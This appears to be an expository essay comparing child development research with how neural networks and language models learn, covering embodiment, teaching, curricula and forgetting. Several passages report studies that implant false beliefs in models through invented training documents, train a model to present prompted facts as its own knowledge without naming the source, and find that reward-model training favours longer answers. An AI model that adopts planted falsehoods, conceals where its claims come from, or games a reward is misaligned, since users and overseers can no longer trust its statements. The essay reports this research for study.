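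Some of what infants learn as crawlers doesn't transfer to walking. Experienced crawlers can judge whether a slope is safe to within about two degrees. New walkers of the same age stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope in 75% of trials, and an experimenter had to catch them. When researchers placed them at the top on their hands and knees, they stood up and walked over the edge about half the time. Networks often fail in a similar way when conditions differ from those in training. But the infants caused the change themselves by learning to walk, and they then gathered the experience they needed.

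Posture also affects what infants see. Kretch, Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Crawling and Walking Infants See the World Differently*, fitted thirty 13-month-olds with head-mounted eye trackers. Half crawled and half walked along a raised path towards a caregiver holding a toy. The caregiver's face was in view at 89% of the walkers' steps but only 44% of the crawlers'. Crawlers could see only the floor at about a quarter of their steps. When they sat up, the face was in view 91% of the time. Because the same infants saw the face far more often when sitting, posture must be the cause, rather than some other difference between crawlers and walkers.

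Sitting also lets infants hold things and turn them over. In 2010 Kasey Soska, Adolph and Scott Johnson found that infants who sat well and often turned toys over while looking at them were better at working out the shape of an object's hidden side. Holding things later helps toddlers learn words. Chen Yu and Linda Smith showed in 2012 that toddlers were more likely to learn an object's name if the object was large in their view when a parent named it, which typically happened when the toddler was holding it. In a more recent study described by Oppenheimer, Yu's team recorded toddlers and parents looking at picture books together. The toddlers' own pointing did more than their parents' to focus attention and clarify what a word meant. But toddlers may point at things that already interest them, so the pointing itself may not be what helps.

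In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein separated the effect of acting from the effect of seeing more by giving pairs of kittens much the same view and letting only one of each pair control it. The kittens lived in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Afterwards, only the kitten that had walked reached out its paws when approaching a surface and reliably avoided a steep drop. The other caught up after a few days of moving freely. This is good evidence that an animal has to move to learn how to guide its movements by sight. It is weaker evidence about how animals learn what things are, and the experiment did not test how people learn words.

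### Exploring what is surprising

Infants can also choose what to investigate. *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) tested 110 infants aged 11 months. Some saw a toy roll down a ramp and stop at a wall, and others saw it apparently pass through the wall. All of them had the same ten seconds to look at the result. An experimenter then showed them that the toy made a sound, such as a squeak. Afterward, the researchers played the sound while the toy and a new object moved, and measured whether infants looked more at the toy.

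Only infants who had seen the impossible event showed that they had learned the sound. They did not look more at the toy when a different sound played, so they weren't just more interested in it. Surprise improved learning only about the object that caused it, since infants did not learn the sound of a different object that the experimenter brought in after an impossible event.

In the last experiment, infants who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it when given a minute to play, while those who had seen a toy hover in mid-air tended to drop it. Stahl and Feigenson interpret this behavior as testing a hypothesis. Each group had only ten infants, and the result for dropping just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the match between surprise and action is less certain than the effect on learning. The effect on learning does seem to extend beyond physics,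 as the laboratory's page *Surprise-Induced Learning* lists a 2025 study in which violations of social expectations also improved infants' learning.

Gradient descent also learns more from a surprising example, because a larger error usually produces steeper slopes. But the network mostly learns about the surprising event itself, whereas the infants learned an unrelated fact about the toy, its sound, as though their learning rate for that toy had risen. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this would be a rise in α, the number that depends on how noticeable a signal is. Engineers could build such a rule into a network, but a network that reads a fixed text still couldn't find out more by handling the toy.

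### Networks that see what a child saw

Researchers can test whether children collect good data by training networks on it. Bambach and colleagues used head cameras and eye trackers to record 26 toddlers and their parents playing with the same 24 toys. They cropped the images around each person's gaze, trained some networks on the toddlers' views and others on the parents', and tested them all on clear photographs of the toys. The networks trained on toddlers' views did better in every comparison.

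The toddlers' pictures were better in two ways. A toy often filled more than 20% of a toddler's view but usually less than 10% of a parent's, and toddlers saw the toys from a wider range of angles. Short arms and a low viewpoint partly explain this, so a child can get better data without deliberately choosing it. The test may also have favoured the toddlers' views, because the test photographs were close-ups too. All the networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the experiment compared how useful the two sets of pictures were and did not show that a network could learn from a toddler's view alone.

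In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on recordings of one child's experience. The recordings covered 61 hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking time, and contained 37,500 transcribed utterances. One part of the network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each utterance. In a method called *contrastive learning*, gradient descent made the two lists more similar if the frame and utterance had occurred together, and less similar if they hadn't.

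The researchers then gave the network a word and asked it to pick the matching picture from four. With pictures from the child's own recordings, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time for 22 words, where guessing would give 25%. When they trained it on frames and utterances paired at random, it scored 26.7%. CLIP, a network that had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%. The network trained on the child's recordings did well on "car" and "crib", which looked much the same each time, and badly on "toy", which can refer to almost anything. It also confused "hand" with sand, because people had mainly mentioned the child's hands during play in the sand.

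The network did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. On photographs of single objects against a white background, it scored 34.7% across 64 words and got more than half of the answers right for only 16 of them. CLIP scored 99.4%. So the network had mostly learned what words referred to in one child's surroundings, while a two-year-old can recognise a ball in a new picture book.

Vong and colleagues conclude that a child could learn many first words by simple association, without built-in assumptions about what words mean. Their result supports this, at least for objects. But their network went over the same recordings many times, and it received words as text instead of having to find them in speech. It also benefited from the child's choices about where to look but could make none of its own. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Brenden Lake extended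 the work to recordings from three children and found that networks could learn words from each child's experience.

A larger test gave more discouraging results. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained some networks on 863 hours of BabyView, the collection of infant head-camera video begun by Long and colleagues, and others on similar amounts of other kinds of material. To measure how well words matched pictures in each collection, they used an existing image-and-text model to compare the real pairs with randomly shuffled ones. A score of 0 means the real pairs matched no better than random ones, and 1 is the highest possible. They then tested the networks on about 3,700 two-choice questions about words and grammar.

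| Training material | Match between words and pictures | Contrastive network | Caption-writing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the networks learned almost nothing useful for this test from the infants' videos. Models trained on web-scale data scored 79% to 93%, but they also have trouble with video from wearable cameras. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which such models correctly answered only 24% to 52% of questions about such video.

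The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both, networks that learned from a child's view learned little that carried over to new kinds of picture. Vong's network closed about 49% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on familiar pictures, but only 13% on unfamiliar ones. Lin's contrastive network, tested on unfamiliar pictures, closed 7% of the gap on questions about single words.

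Lin and colleagues blame the poor match between words and pictures. To test this, they gave some or all of the photographs the wrong captions. The contrastive network's score fell from 66.5% to 48.8% when all the captions were wrong, so the match matters. But with three-quarters of them wrong, the network still scored 61.2%, much better than with the infants' videos. The videos probably have other problems too. They are full of blur and partial views, and they look less like the test pictures than the photographs do.

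Infants learn from this material, perhaps by following a parent's gaze, remembering what happened a minute ago, or linking words to what they are doing. Lin and colleagues suggest adding all three abilities to future networks. They have turned their test into a public competition in which entrants may train their networks only on the infants' videos.

### Blurred vision first

A newborn sees the world roughly twenty times less sharply than an adult, with little contrast or colour. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues suggested that this might help children learn to recognise faces. They trained networks on blurred faces and then on sharp ones, and these networks recognised faces at more levels of blur than networks trained only on sharp faces. The idea came from children who were born with cataracts and gained sight through surgery years later. These children started out with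 sharper vision than a newborn's and had lasting trouble recognising faces, though the years of seeing they missed might also explain this.

In 2021 Hojin Jang and Frank Tong found the benefit for faces but not for ordinary objects. Networks that first learned objects from blurred pictures largely lost the ability to recognise blurred objects after training on sharp pictures.

Blur might also make networks rely more on shape, since it removes fine texture. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape about 96% of the time and a standard network's only 22%. In 2025 Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues trained networks on pictures that gained sharpness, contrast and colour as a growing child's vision does. These networks relied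 on shape more than any earlier published model and coped better with distorted pictures.

A network can also get this result without an infant-like sequence. In 2023 a Google network with 22 billion parameters chose shape 87% of the time after training on about four billion pictures. The sequence seems to substitute for a great deal of extra data. The order of infants' experiences may also help. According to Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby*, a baby's view changes slowly at first and becomes richer as the baby learns to sit, reach and crawl. In 2023 Saber Sheybani, Linda Smith and colleagues trained networks on head-camera video from infants of different ages. The networks did best when they started with the youngest infants' videos, apparently because these were slow and simple.

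### Blind and deaf children

Yann LeCun has made the strongest argument that children's senses give them more data than language models get. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. The same method gives a ratio of about 16 for Qwen 3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. On this view, children learn well because they have had more data, not because they use it more efficiently. But the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next.

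Blind children are a more serious problem for this argument, because they miss almost all of those bytes and still grow up to speak normally. Blindness alone does not lower intelligence either. If visual data were what let a child learn language from a few million words, blind children should need far more speech than other children, or never learn to talk properly. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) summarises the research on blind children's language. They use "look", "see" and colour words appropriately from an early age, and their grammar develops on the same timeline as that of sighted children. They know fewer words for things that people can see but not touch, such as "moon" and "flag", and in some studies they make more mistakes with speech sounds that are visible on the lips.

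Blind children are somewhat slower to start talking. In 2024 Erin Campbell, Elika Bergelson and colleagues used CDI checklists to compare 40 blind children with more than 6,500 sighted ones. The blind children were on average about half a year behind in the number of words they said, though this varied a great deal. They said much the same kinds of words as the sighted children. Sight therefore helps children start talking, but a half-year delay is very small compared with the thousandfold gap between children and language models.

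Deaf children provide similar evidence that missing a sense harms language learning much less than missing early exposure to a language. Those who see a sign language from birth learn it at about the same ages as hearing children learn to speak. In 2021 Naomi Caselli, Jennie Pyers and Amy Lieberman found that even deaf children of hearing parents had normal vocabulary growth if they began to see American Sign Language by six months. By contrast, deaf children who have no full language in their early years often have lasting difficulties with grammar.

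Supporters of embodiment reply that blind children still have touch, movement and other people. These children can handle toys, drop them and hear them land, and adults can talk about whatever the child is holding. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* cites a 2025 study that found no systematic difference between what blind and sighted children hear. So parents seem to make up for the missing sense without any special technique, perhaps by drawing attention to things the child can touch or hear. The reply is good if a body helps by providing well-chosen data or grounding. It doesn't save the argument about quantity, because blind children learn language with much less sensory data.

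Children with a severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk. In 2002 Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll reported that the language of such children was not delayed and was in some respects ahead. Walking and fetching things therefore can't be essential for learning to talk, even though they change what most infants see and hear. These children can still choose where to look and ask for what they want, so their success doesn't rule out an important role for self-chosen experience.

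A blind child can ground some visual words in her own experience. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who, at the age of three, raised her hands when they asked her to "look up". Blindfolded sighted children of the same age turned their faces upwards. For the blind girl, "look" meant exploring with the hands. But she could not have learned colour words by touch. Blind people learn that grass is green mainly from what others say, much as a language model does from text.

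Grounding also has mixed effects in networks. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that pictures helped networks learn some aspects of word meaning from a small amount of text. With more text, networks trained without pictures did as well or better. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with infants' videos, training on pictures and words together lowered two networks' scores on a text-only language test, one from 72.4% to 71.4% and the other from 58.8% to 54.6%. With current methods, pictures help networks connect words to things but do little to reduce how much language the networks need.

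## Learning by being taught

People, blind or sighted, learn much more than colour words from what others say. A child who hears "whales are not fish" may also stop expecting whales to have gills and lay eggs. Training a network on that sentence makes the sentence more probable, along with whatever else depends on the same weights, but the network often learns little about what the sentence implies. Models are usually better at drawing those implications when the sentence is in their input. Children also learn a great deal, including most of their grammar, without anyone setting out to teach them.

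### What one sentence changes

In 1990 Susan Gelman and John Coley showed two-and-a-half-year-olds a picture of a bird, told them that it lived in a nest, and asked whether other animals did too. When the experimenters didn't name the other animals, the children went by appearance and tended to say that a dodo didn't. When the experimenters called the dodo "a bird", the children more often said that it did, although nobody had told them where dodos live.

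Children don't always revise their beliefs neatly when they are taught something new. In 1992 Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer interviewed 60 primary school children about the shape of the Earth. Many said it was round, but in their drawings and other answers they placed people on flat ground inside a hollow ball, or described two Earths, one round and one flat. They seemed to have fitted the new fact around what they already believed. Later researchers used simpler questions and found fewer of these mixed beliefs.

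A gradient step adjusts individual predictions. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token actually came next. Suppose that after "Whales are not" the model gives "small" a probability of 60%, "dangerous" 30% and "fish" 10%. If "fish" comes next, the slopes are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. A gradient step on the scores with a learning rate of 1 raises "fish" to 31% and lowers "small" to 41% and "dangerous" to 28%.

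In a real network, the step changes weights instead of scores, so it also affects other predictions that use those weights. The loss on this sentence doesn't depend on what the model would predict about gills, so the step may make that prediction better or worse. It could even make "fish" more likely after "Whales are", because the two beginnings are similar.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts, most of them strange. They put one text at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches. One text called vermilion the colour most often associated with joy. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" to describe human skin, polluted water and sand. The effect was much weaker for questions that had nothing to do with colour.

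The probability the model gave the key word before training predicted the spillover, which was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand and rare when it was higher. Sun and colleagues reduced the spillover by 50% to 95%, by rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually or by discarding the largest weight changes.

### What children make of a teacher

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have argued that infants are prepared from birth to be taught. In their theory of *natural pedagogy*, eye contact and a sing-song voice lead infants to expect that someone is about to show them something, and to assume that what they are shown is true in general. In 2008 Atsushi Senju and Csibra showed six-month-olds videos of a woman turning to look at one of two toys. The infants followed her gaze only if she had first looked straight at them or greeted them in the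 voice adults use with babies.

Such signals may simply get infants' attention. In 2014 Joanna Szufnarowska and colleagues found that six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze after the adult shivered, though shivering isn't an invitation to learn.

The evidence from older children is stronger. In 2012 Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman let preschoolers see that an object called a "blicket" could pick up paper clips. The children then got more blickets, which looked the same but weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to make these work if the experimenter had deliberately demonstrated the first one than if they had seen the same thing happen by accident. They apparently took the demonstration to be about blickets in general.

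Teaching can also make children explore less. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz, Laura Schulz and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of tubes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. With one group, the experimenter said she would show them how the toy worked and made it squeak. With a second group, she did the same but broke off and left. With a third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth group saw no demonstration. The first group played for less time and found fewer of the other functions than the other groups did.

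The children's behaviour makes sense if they assumed that a helpful teacher would have shown them everything. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does more than squeak. A teacher who knows the toy would always show just the squeak if that were all it did, but perhaps only 20% of the time if it did more. By Bayes' rule, the chance of further functions falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. An accidental squeak is about equally likely either way, so it leaves the chance at about 50%. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after overhearing one given to an adult.

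In training, by contrast, a gradient step lowers the probability of every token except the one that came next, regardless of why the writer left the others out. A trained language model might still make the child's inference if its input described the lesson.

Children also consider who is speaking. In 2004 Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris had three- and four-year-olds watch one adult name familiar objects correctly while another called a ball a shoe. When the two adults then gave different names for an unfamiliar object, children who had noticed which adult was wrong tended to believe the other. But in 2010, when Vikram Jaswal and colleagues had an adult repeatedly tell three-year-olds that a sticker was under the wrong cup, many of the children believed her every time, though they quickly stopped trusting an arrow that was wrong just as often.

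Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in models in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as true, and varied how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed. Credibility made little difference to whether the models adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the training's effect somewhat on some tests. Consistent repetition mattered more than credibility in this experiment, but earlier work had suggested that models can learn to favour reliable-looking sources, so the question isn't settled.

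### Correction and learning without lessons

Parents often correct what children say, but mostly when it is untrue. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied recordings of three young children and found that parents' approval depended on whether a statement was true, not on its grammar. When a girl called Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother answered "That's right". Many linguists concluded that children must learn grammar without being told which sentences are ungrammatical, and some argued that part of grammar must therefore be inborn.

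Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark disputed this in 2003. They studied five children aged two to four who were learning English or French, and counted how often adults rephrased what the children said. When one child, Abe, said "I want butter mine", his father offered to "put butter on it", and Abe then said "I need butter on it". Adults rephrased mistakes more often than they repeated correct sentences, and rephrased most with younger children. The children often took up the new form or acknowledged it.

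Both studies can be right, because Brown and Hanlon counted approval and disapproval, while Chouinard and Clark counted rephrasing. Researchers still dispute whether children need such feedback. In 1993 Gary Marcus calculated that parents responded so inconsistently that a child might have to repeat the same wrong sentence about 85 times to be reasonably sure it was wrong. His calculation assumes that the child learns only from how often parents respond in a certain way. Rephrasing gives the child more information, because it also supplies the right words.

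Language models get a form of negative evidence from ordinary text. Whenever "went" comes next, a gradient step lowers the probability of "goed" without anyone marking it as an error. A child who expects "goed" and hears "went" could learn in a similar way. But the same step also lowers the probability of acceptable alternatives, as it did with "small" in the whale example, so the model needs many examples to distinguish errors from acceptable words that happened not to occur.

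Children can learn to talk with little speech directed at them. In 2020 Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson reported on ten children under three in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, where adults spoke to them for less than four minutes an hour on average. The children still began to babble, say words and combine words at about the usual ages. The sample was small and the milestones are coarse, but the findings suggest that children don't need regular conversation lessons to learn to talk.

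Children also pick up skills by watching others. In 2009 Maricela Correa-Chávez and Barbara Rogoff had a woman teach one child to make a toy while a sibling waited nearby. The sibling later had a chance to make the same toy. Guatemalan Mayan siblings whose mothers had little schooling had watched more closely and needed less help than middle-class European American siblings.

Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* describes a framework, based on research from several fields, in which children learn language quickly because they explore and seek new experiences. Teaching is therefore only a small part of the difference between a young child and a network. It matters more for facts that a child couldn't easily discover, such as that whales are mammals.

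### A fact in the input and a fact in the weights

A developer can teach a language model a fact either by putting it in the model's input or by training the model on it. Slocum and colleagues compared the two using 24 false facts, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For the training, they fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 varied documents about each fact.

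With both methods, models used the new temperature in direct answers and also when writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. But a model with the fact only in its input often gave it up when a second model argued against it. The fine-tuned models usually kept all but the most implausible facts, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

Models usually had to train on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, before they began to adopt a false fact. Training on many paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when models answered direct questions about the fact, but much worse when they answered questions about its consequences. Even after training, models could be inconsistent. One used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

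The facts in these experiments contradicted what the models had learned earlier, so a new fact with no competing evidence might take less training. But a child who has always thought whales are fish also has to learn something that contradicts an earlier belief.

Models' explanations also differ depending on whether a fact came from the prompt or from fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an ordinary model's answer relied on a false fact in its prompt, the model almost always mentioned the source. Models fine-tuned on the fact presented it as their own knowledge. Young children are more like the fine-tuned models in this respect. In 1994 Marjorie Taylor and colleagues taught preschoolers new facts, and many of the children soon claimed to have known them for a long time.

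Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to treat facts in its input as its own knowledge. They wrote a few hundred documents about each of many false facts, put the relevant fact before each document, and trained the model to predict the document. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning its source rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. The model had learned a general way of using what it was told, which one gradient step on one fact doesn't provide. It still gave in to pressure more easily than models fine-tuned on the fact itself.

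### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The models could answer what Barrington had directed, but almost never gave her name when asked who directed the film. The researchers called this the *reversal curse*. It also affected facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

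The loss explains much of this. Training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, but doesn't directly reward predicting A after B. People also find some sequences, such as the alphabet, hard to reverse. But after learning pairs of words, adults recall either word from the other about equally well.

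The problem largely disappears when the statements are in a model's input. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed the facts about invented celebrities almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in its input, but almost never after fine-tuning on that dataset.

The same paper includes a close equivalent of the whale example. It takes 110 real categories and replaces the words with nonsense, so that "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. For some categories, the model learned only which larger group they belonged to and had to infer everything else. This was very hard for fine-tuned models, and putting the documents in the input helped only slightly. So in-context learning doesn't always give models the flexibility that a child might show.

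Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data also stated what followed from the documents. The researchers had a model read the documents and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, then added these to the training data. Models fine-tuned on this larger set often did better than models given the original documents in their input. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gain for ordinary encyclopedia passages. After training on a passage alone, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.5% of questions about it correctly, hardly better than before. Adding implications written by GPT-4.1 to the training data raised this to 46.3%.

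Another repair changes what the model has to predict. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on facts with some words blanked out. The models saw most facts in both directions and were tested on facts they had seen in only one.

| Facts | Fill-in-the-blank network | Language model trained with blanks | Either one, if the first name was never blanked out |
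|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models given ordinary next-token training scored close to zero. The last column shows that models learned to produce the first name only if training had made them predict it. Their internal activity also differed so much between a fact and its reverse that Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models stored the two as separate entries, so the repair's right answers apparently come from teaching the fact twice.

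A model may have learned a fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), identical training on new facts led to different results depending on which kinds of request the model had practised earlier. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning often stores facts in early or very late layers, where the model can recall them but the middle layers can't use them for multi-step reasoning. Moving the stored information to the right place restored much of the reasoning.

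*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) found that standard training mostly taught networks what was useful for the task at hand. The paper compares this problem to a classic experiment in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through a maze. When the rats later became hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the food or water they had previously ignored. Networks could use past examples for a new purpose much better when those examples were put back into their input, although the researchers chose the relevant examples for them.

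Theory also gives a reason to expect in-context learning to do well. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), if all the examples fit in the input and the model retains them, fine-tuning can add no more than the model loses by using its input imperfectly. If fine-tuning still does better, the model must have failed to use some of the information in its input.

### Scores and reasons

Teachers can explain why an answer is wrong, but the most common form of human feedback to language models is a choice between two answers. A reward model usually turns these choices into scores, using the formula

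P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score of an answer. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match people's choices.

Suppose one answer says that whales are mammals because they breathe air and feed their young milk, another says they are fish because they live in the sea, and a judge picks the first. That choice carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether the judge cared about the biology, the length or the tone. The reward model has to infer the reason from many comparisons and may get it wrong. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that much of the improvement in reward during this kind of training came from longer answers.

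A child who doesn't get a reason can ask for one. In 2009 Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found that preschoolers who asked "why" and got an answer that explained nothing tended to repeat the question or offer an explanation of their own. When they got an explanation, they were more likely to agree or ask a follow-up question.

Some developers now train models on reasons too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The new version replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The explanations still affect the model only through gradient steps that make certain text more probable. But the fine-tuning experiments suggest that they could help, especially if training applies them to many different situations, because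 they state connections that a bare rule leaves out.

In one BabyLM contest, a small model learned from a larger model's feedback, which could be text or just a score. The small model had no access to the larger model's internal workings or its probabilities for each word. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* reports that no entry beat the best models trained on text alone.

Some entries did improve at what they had practised. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a version of Llama scored a small model's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. A million words of this practice improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary training would have. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models trained only on conversation did worse than others on most standard tests but were good at recognising a suitable reply. The competition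 mainly tests grammar and general language skills, so these results show only that this kind of teaching didn't replace reading, not that teaching is useless.

### The order of lessons

A teacher also decides what to teach first. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), the psychologist Jeffrey Elman argued that learners may need to start with something simple. He trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network had a kind of memory, because its internal activity after each word became part of its input for the next. It failed to learn the grammar when it trained on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start.

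Elman then divided training into five stages. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, and each later stage replaced another 2,500 of them with complex ones until none were left. This time the network succeeded and could handle new sentences. But children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also tried limiting the network's memory instead of simplifying the sentences. He erased its memory after every three or four words at first, then gradually less often. This worked just as well. The short memory had the same effect as starting with simple sentences, because the network could at first learn only from relationships between nearby words. Elman suggested that young children's limited memory might help them in the same way.

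Douglas Rohde and David Plaut couldn't reproduce this result. In 1999 they reported that similar networks learned at least as well from the full language as they did in stages, and that starting with simple sentences was often a disadvantage. The advantage of including complex sentences from the start grew when the sentences also followed rules of meaning, such as which animals chase which. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full language because its starting weights were too small, though Elman had reported the same result with various starting weights. His result therefore doesn't show that networks of this kind need simple lessons first, and it gives little support to the idea that children do.

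Parents may simplify their speech anyway. In 2009 Brandon Roy, Michael Frank and Deb Roy analysed recordings made in one boy's home and found that adults used a word in shorter and shorter sentences until he first said it, and in longer ones afterwards. Neither Elman's stages nor a fixed curriculum adapts to the learner in this way.

Starting with easy examples can help people and networks in other tasks. *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks* (Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2025) had 200 people watch moving coloured dots and press one of two keys. Yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down required one key, and the other two combinations required the other. The task was harder when fewer of the dots moved together. The study also trained small networks on an equivalent problem, 10,000 for each order of difficulty, and then tested both the people and the networks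 on hard examples.

| Order of training | People over 65% correct | Networks over 65% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 60% | 11.5% |
| Mixed difficulty | 40% | 1.1% |
| Hard throughout | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly one half of the rule, then the other | 16% | 0% |

In the last order, a learner might see mostly yellow dots first and mostly blue ones later. Nearly all the networks and most of the people were doing well by the end of training, but they had learned the second half of the rule at the expense of the first. With much more practice on hard examples, networks that had started with hard or mixed examples caught up with the easy-to-hard group, but those that had learned the rule in halves never did. The researchers didn't test whether people would recover.

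The best order also depends on how the network learns. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best sequence for a simple network that had to learn which parts of its input mattered. With a fixed learning rate, the best order was easy, then hard, then easy again. This balanced the benefits of going from hard to easy, which brought the network's useful weights closer to the right answer, and from easy to hard, which made it rely less on irrelevant parts of the input. With a strong penalty on large weights, starting with hard examples was better. If the learning rate could also change, easy-to-hard was best in every case they examined, with the rate dropping sharply when the hard examples began.

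These benefits don't automatically carry over to large networks. Strittmatter and colleagues note that earlier work found the easy-to-hard advantage in small networks but not in deep ones. This fits the disappointing results of most curricula in the BabyLM competition, although Warstadt and colleagues reported a significant gain from one curriculum in its first year.

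## Learning from few examples, and forgetting

Three-year-olds who hear a new word once can often pick out the right object straight away, but most have forgotten the word a week later. Gradient descent usually needs many repetitions, because each example changes the weights only slightly, and larger changes damage what the weights already store. Brains seem to reduce this problem by combining a fast memory system with a slow one. In-context learning in language models is fast but temporary.

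### Why large weight changes overwrite old knowledge

Suppose a one-layer network has inputs for "robin", "bird" and "penguin", and should predict 1 for animals that fly and −1 for animals that don't. A robin switches on the first two inputs and a penguin the last two, so both predictions depend on the "bird" weight. If the weights start at zero and the network trains only on robins, the weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the network correctly predicts 1 for a robin.

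The network predicts 0.5 for a penguin, which is 1.5 too high. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step lowers the "bird" and "penguin" weights by 0.75 each. This corrects the penguin prediction after a single example, but the prediction for a robin falls from 1 to 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step lowers the robin prediction only to 0.925, but it also removes only a tenth of the penguin error. Removing 90% of that error takes 22 steps, which lower the robin prediction to about 0.32.

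So small steps protect old knowledge only if training keeps including the old examples. If robins and penguins alternate at the higher learning rate, the robin prediction just after each penguin rises from 0.25 to 0.81 and then to 0.95. The weights approach 1, 0 and −1, which give the right answer for both animals.

### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this forgetting can be in a network trained by backpropagation. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They taught a network 17 sums that included a one, such as 9 + 1, until it got them all right, and then trained it on 17 sums that included a two. Within five rounds of the new sums, it got only 20% of the old ones right. After ten rounds it got 1% right, and after 15 it got none right.

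People also forget old material when they learn something that conflicts with it, but more gradually than networks do. In a 1959 experiment, participants learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned a new adjective for each syllable. Their memory of the old pairs faded slowly, while a network trained on a similar task lost its old pairs abruptly. McCloskey and Cohen called this abrupt loss *catastrophic interference*, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

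Networks forget because they store different facts in the same weights, and this sharing also lets them generalise. A network with separate weights for every fact would not overwrite anything, but it couldn't apply what it knew about robins to a new bird. Some early attempts to reduce forgetting made only a few hidden units respond to each item, and the networks forgot less but generalised less well.

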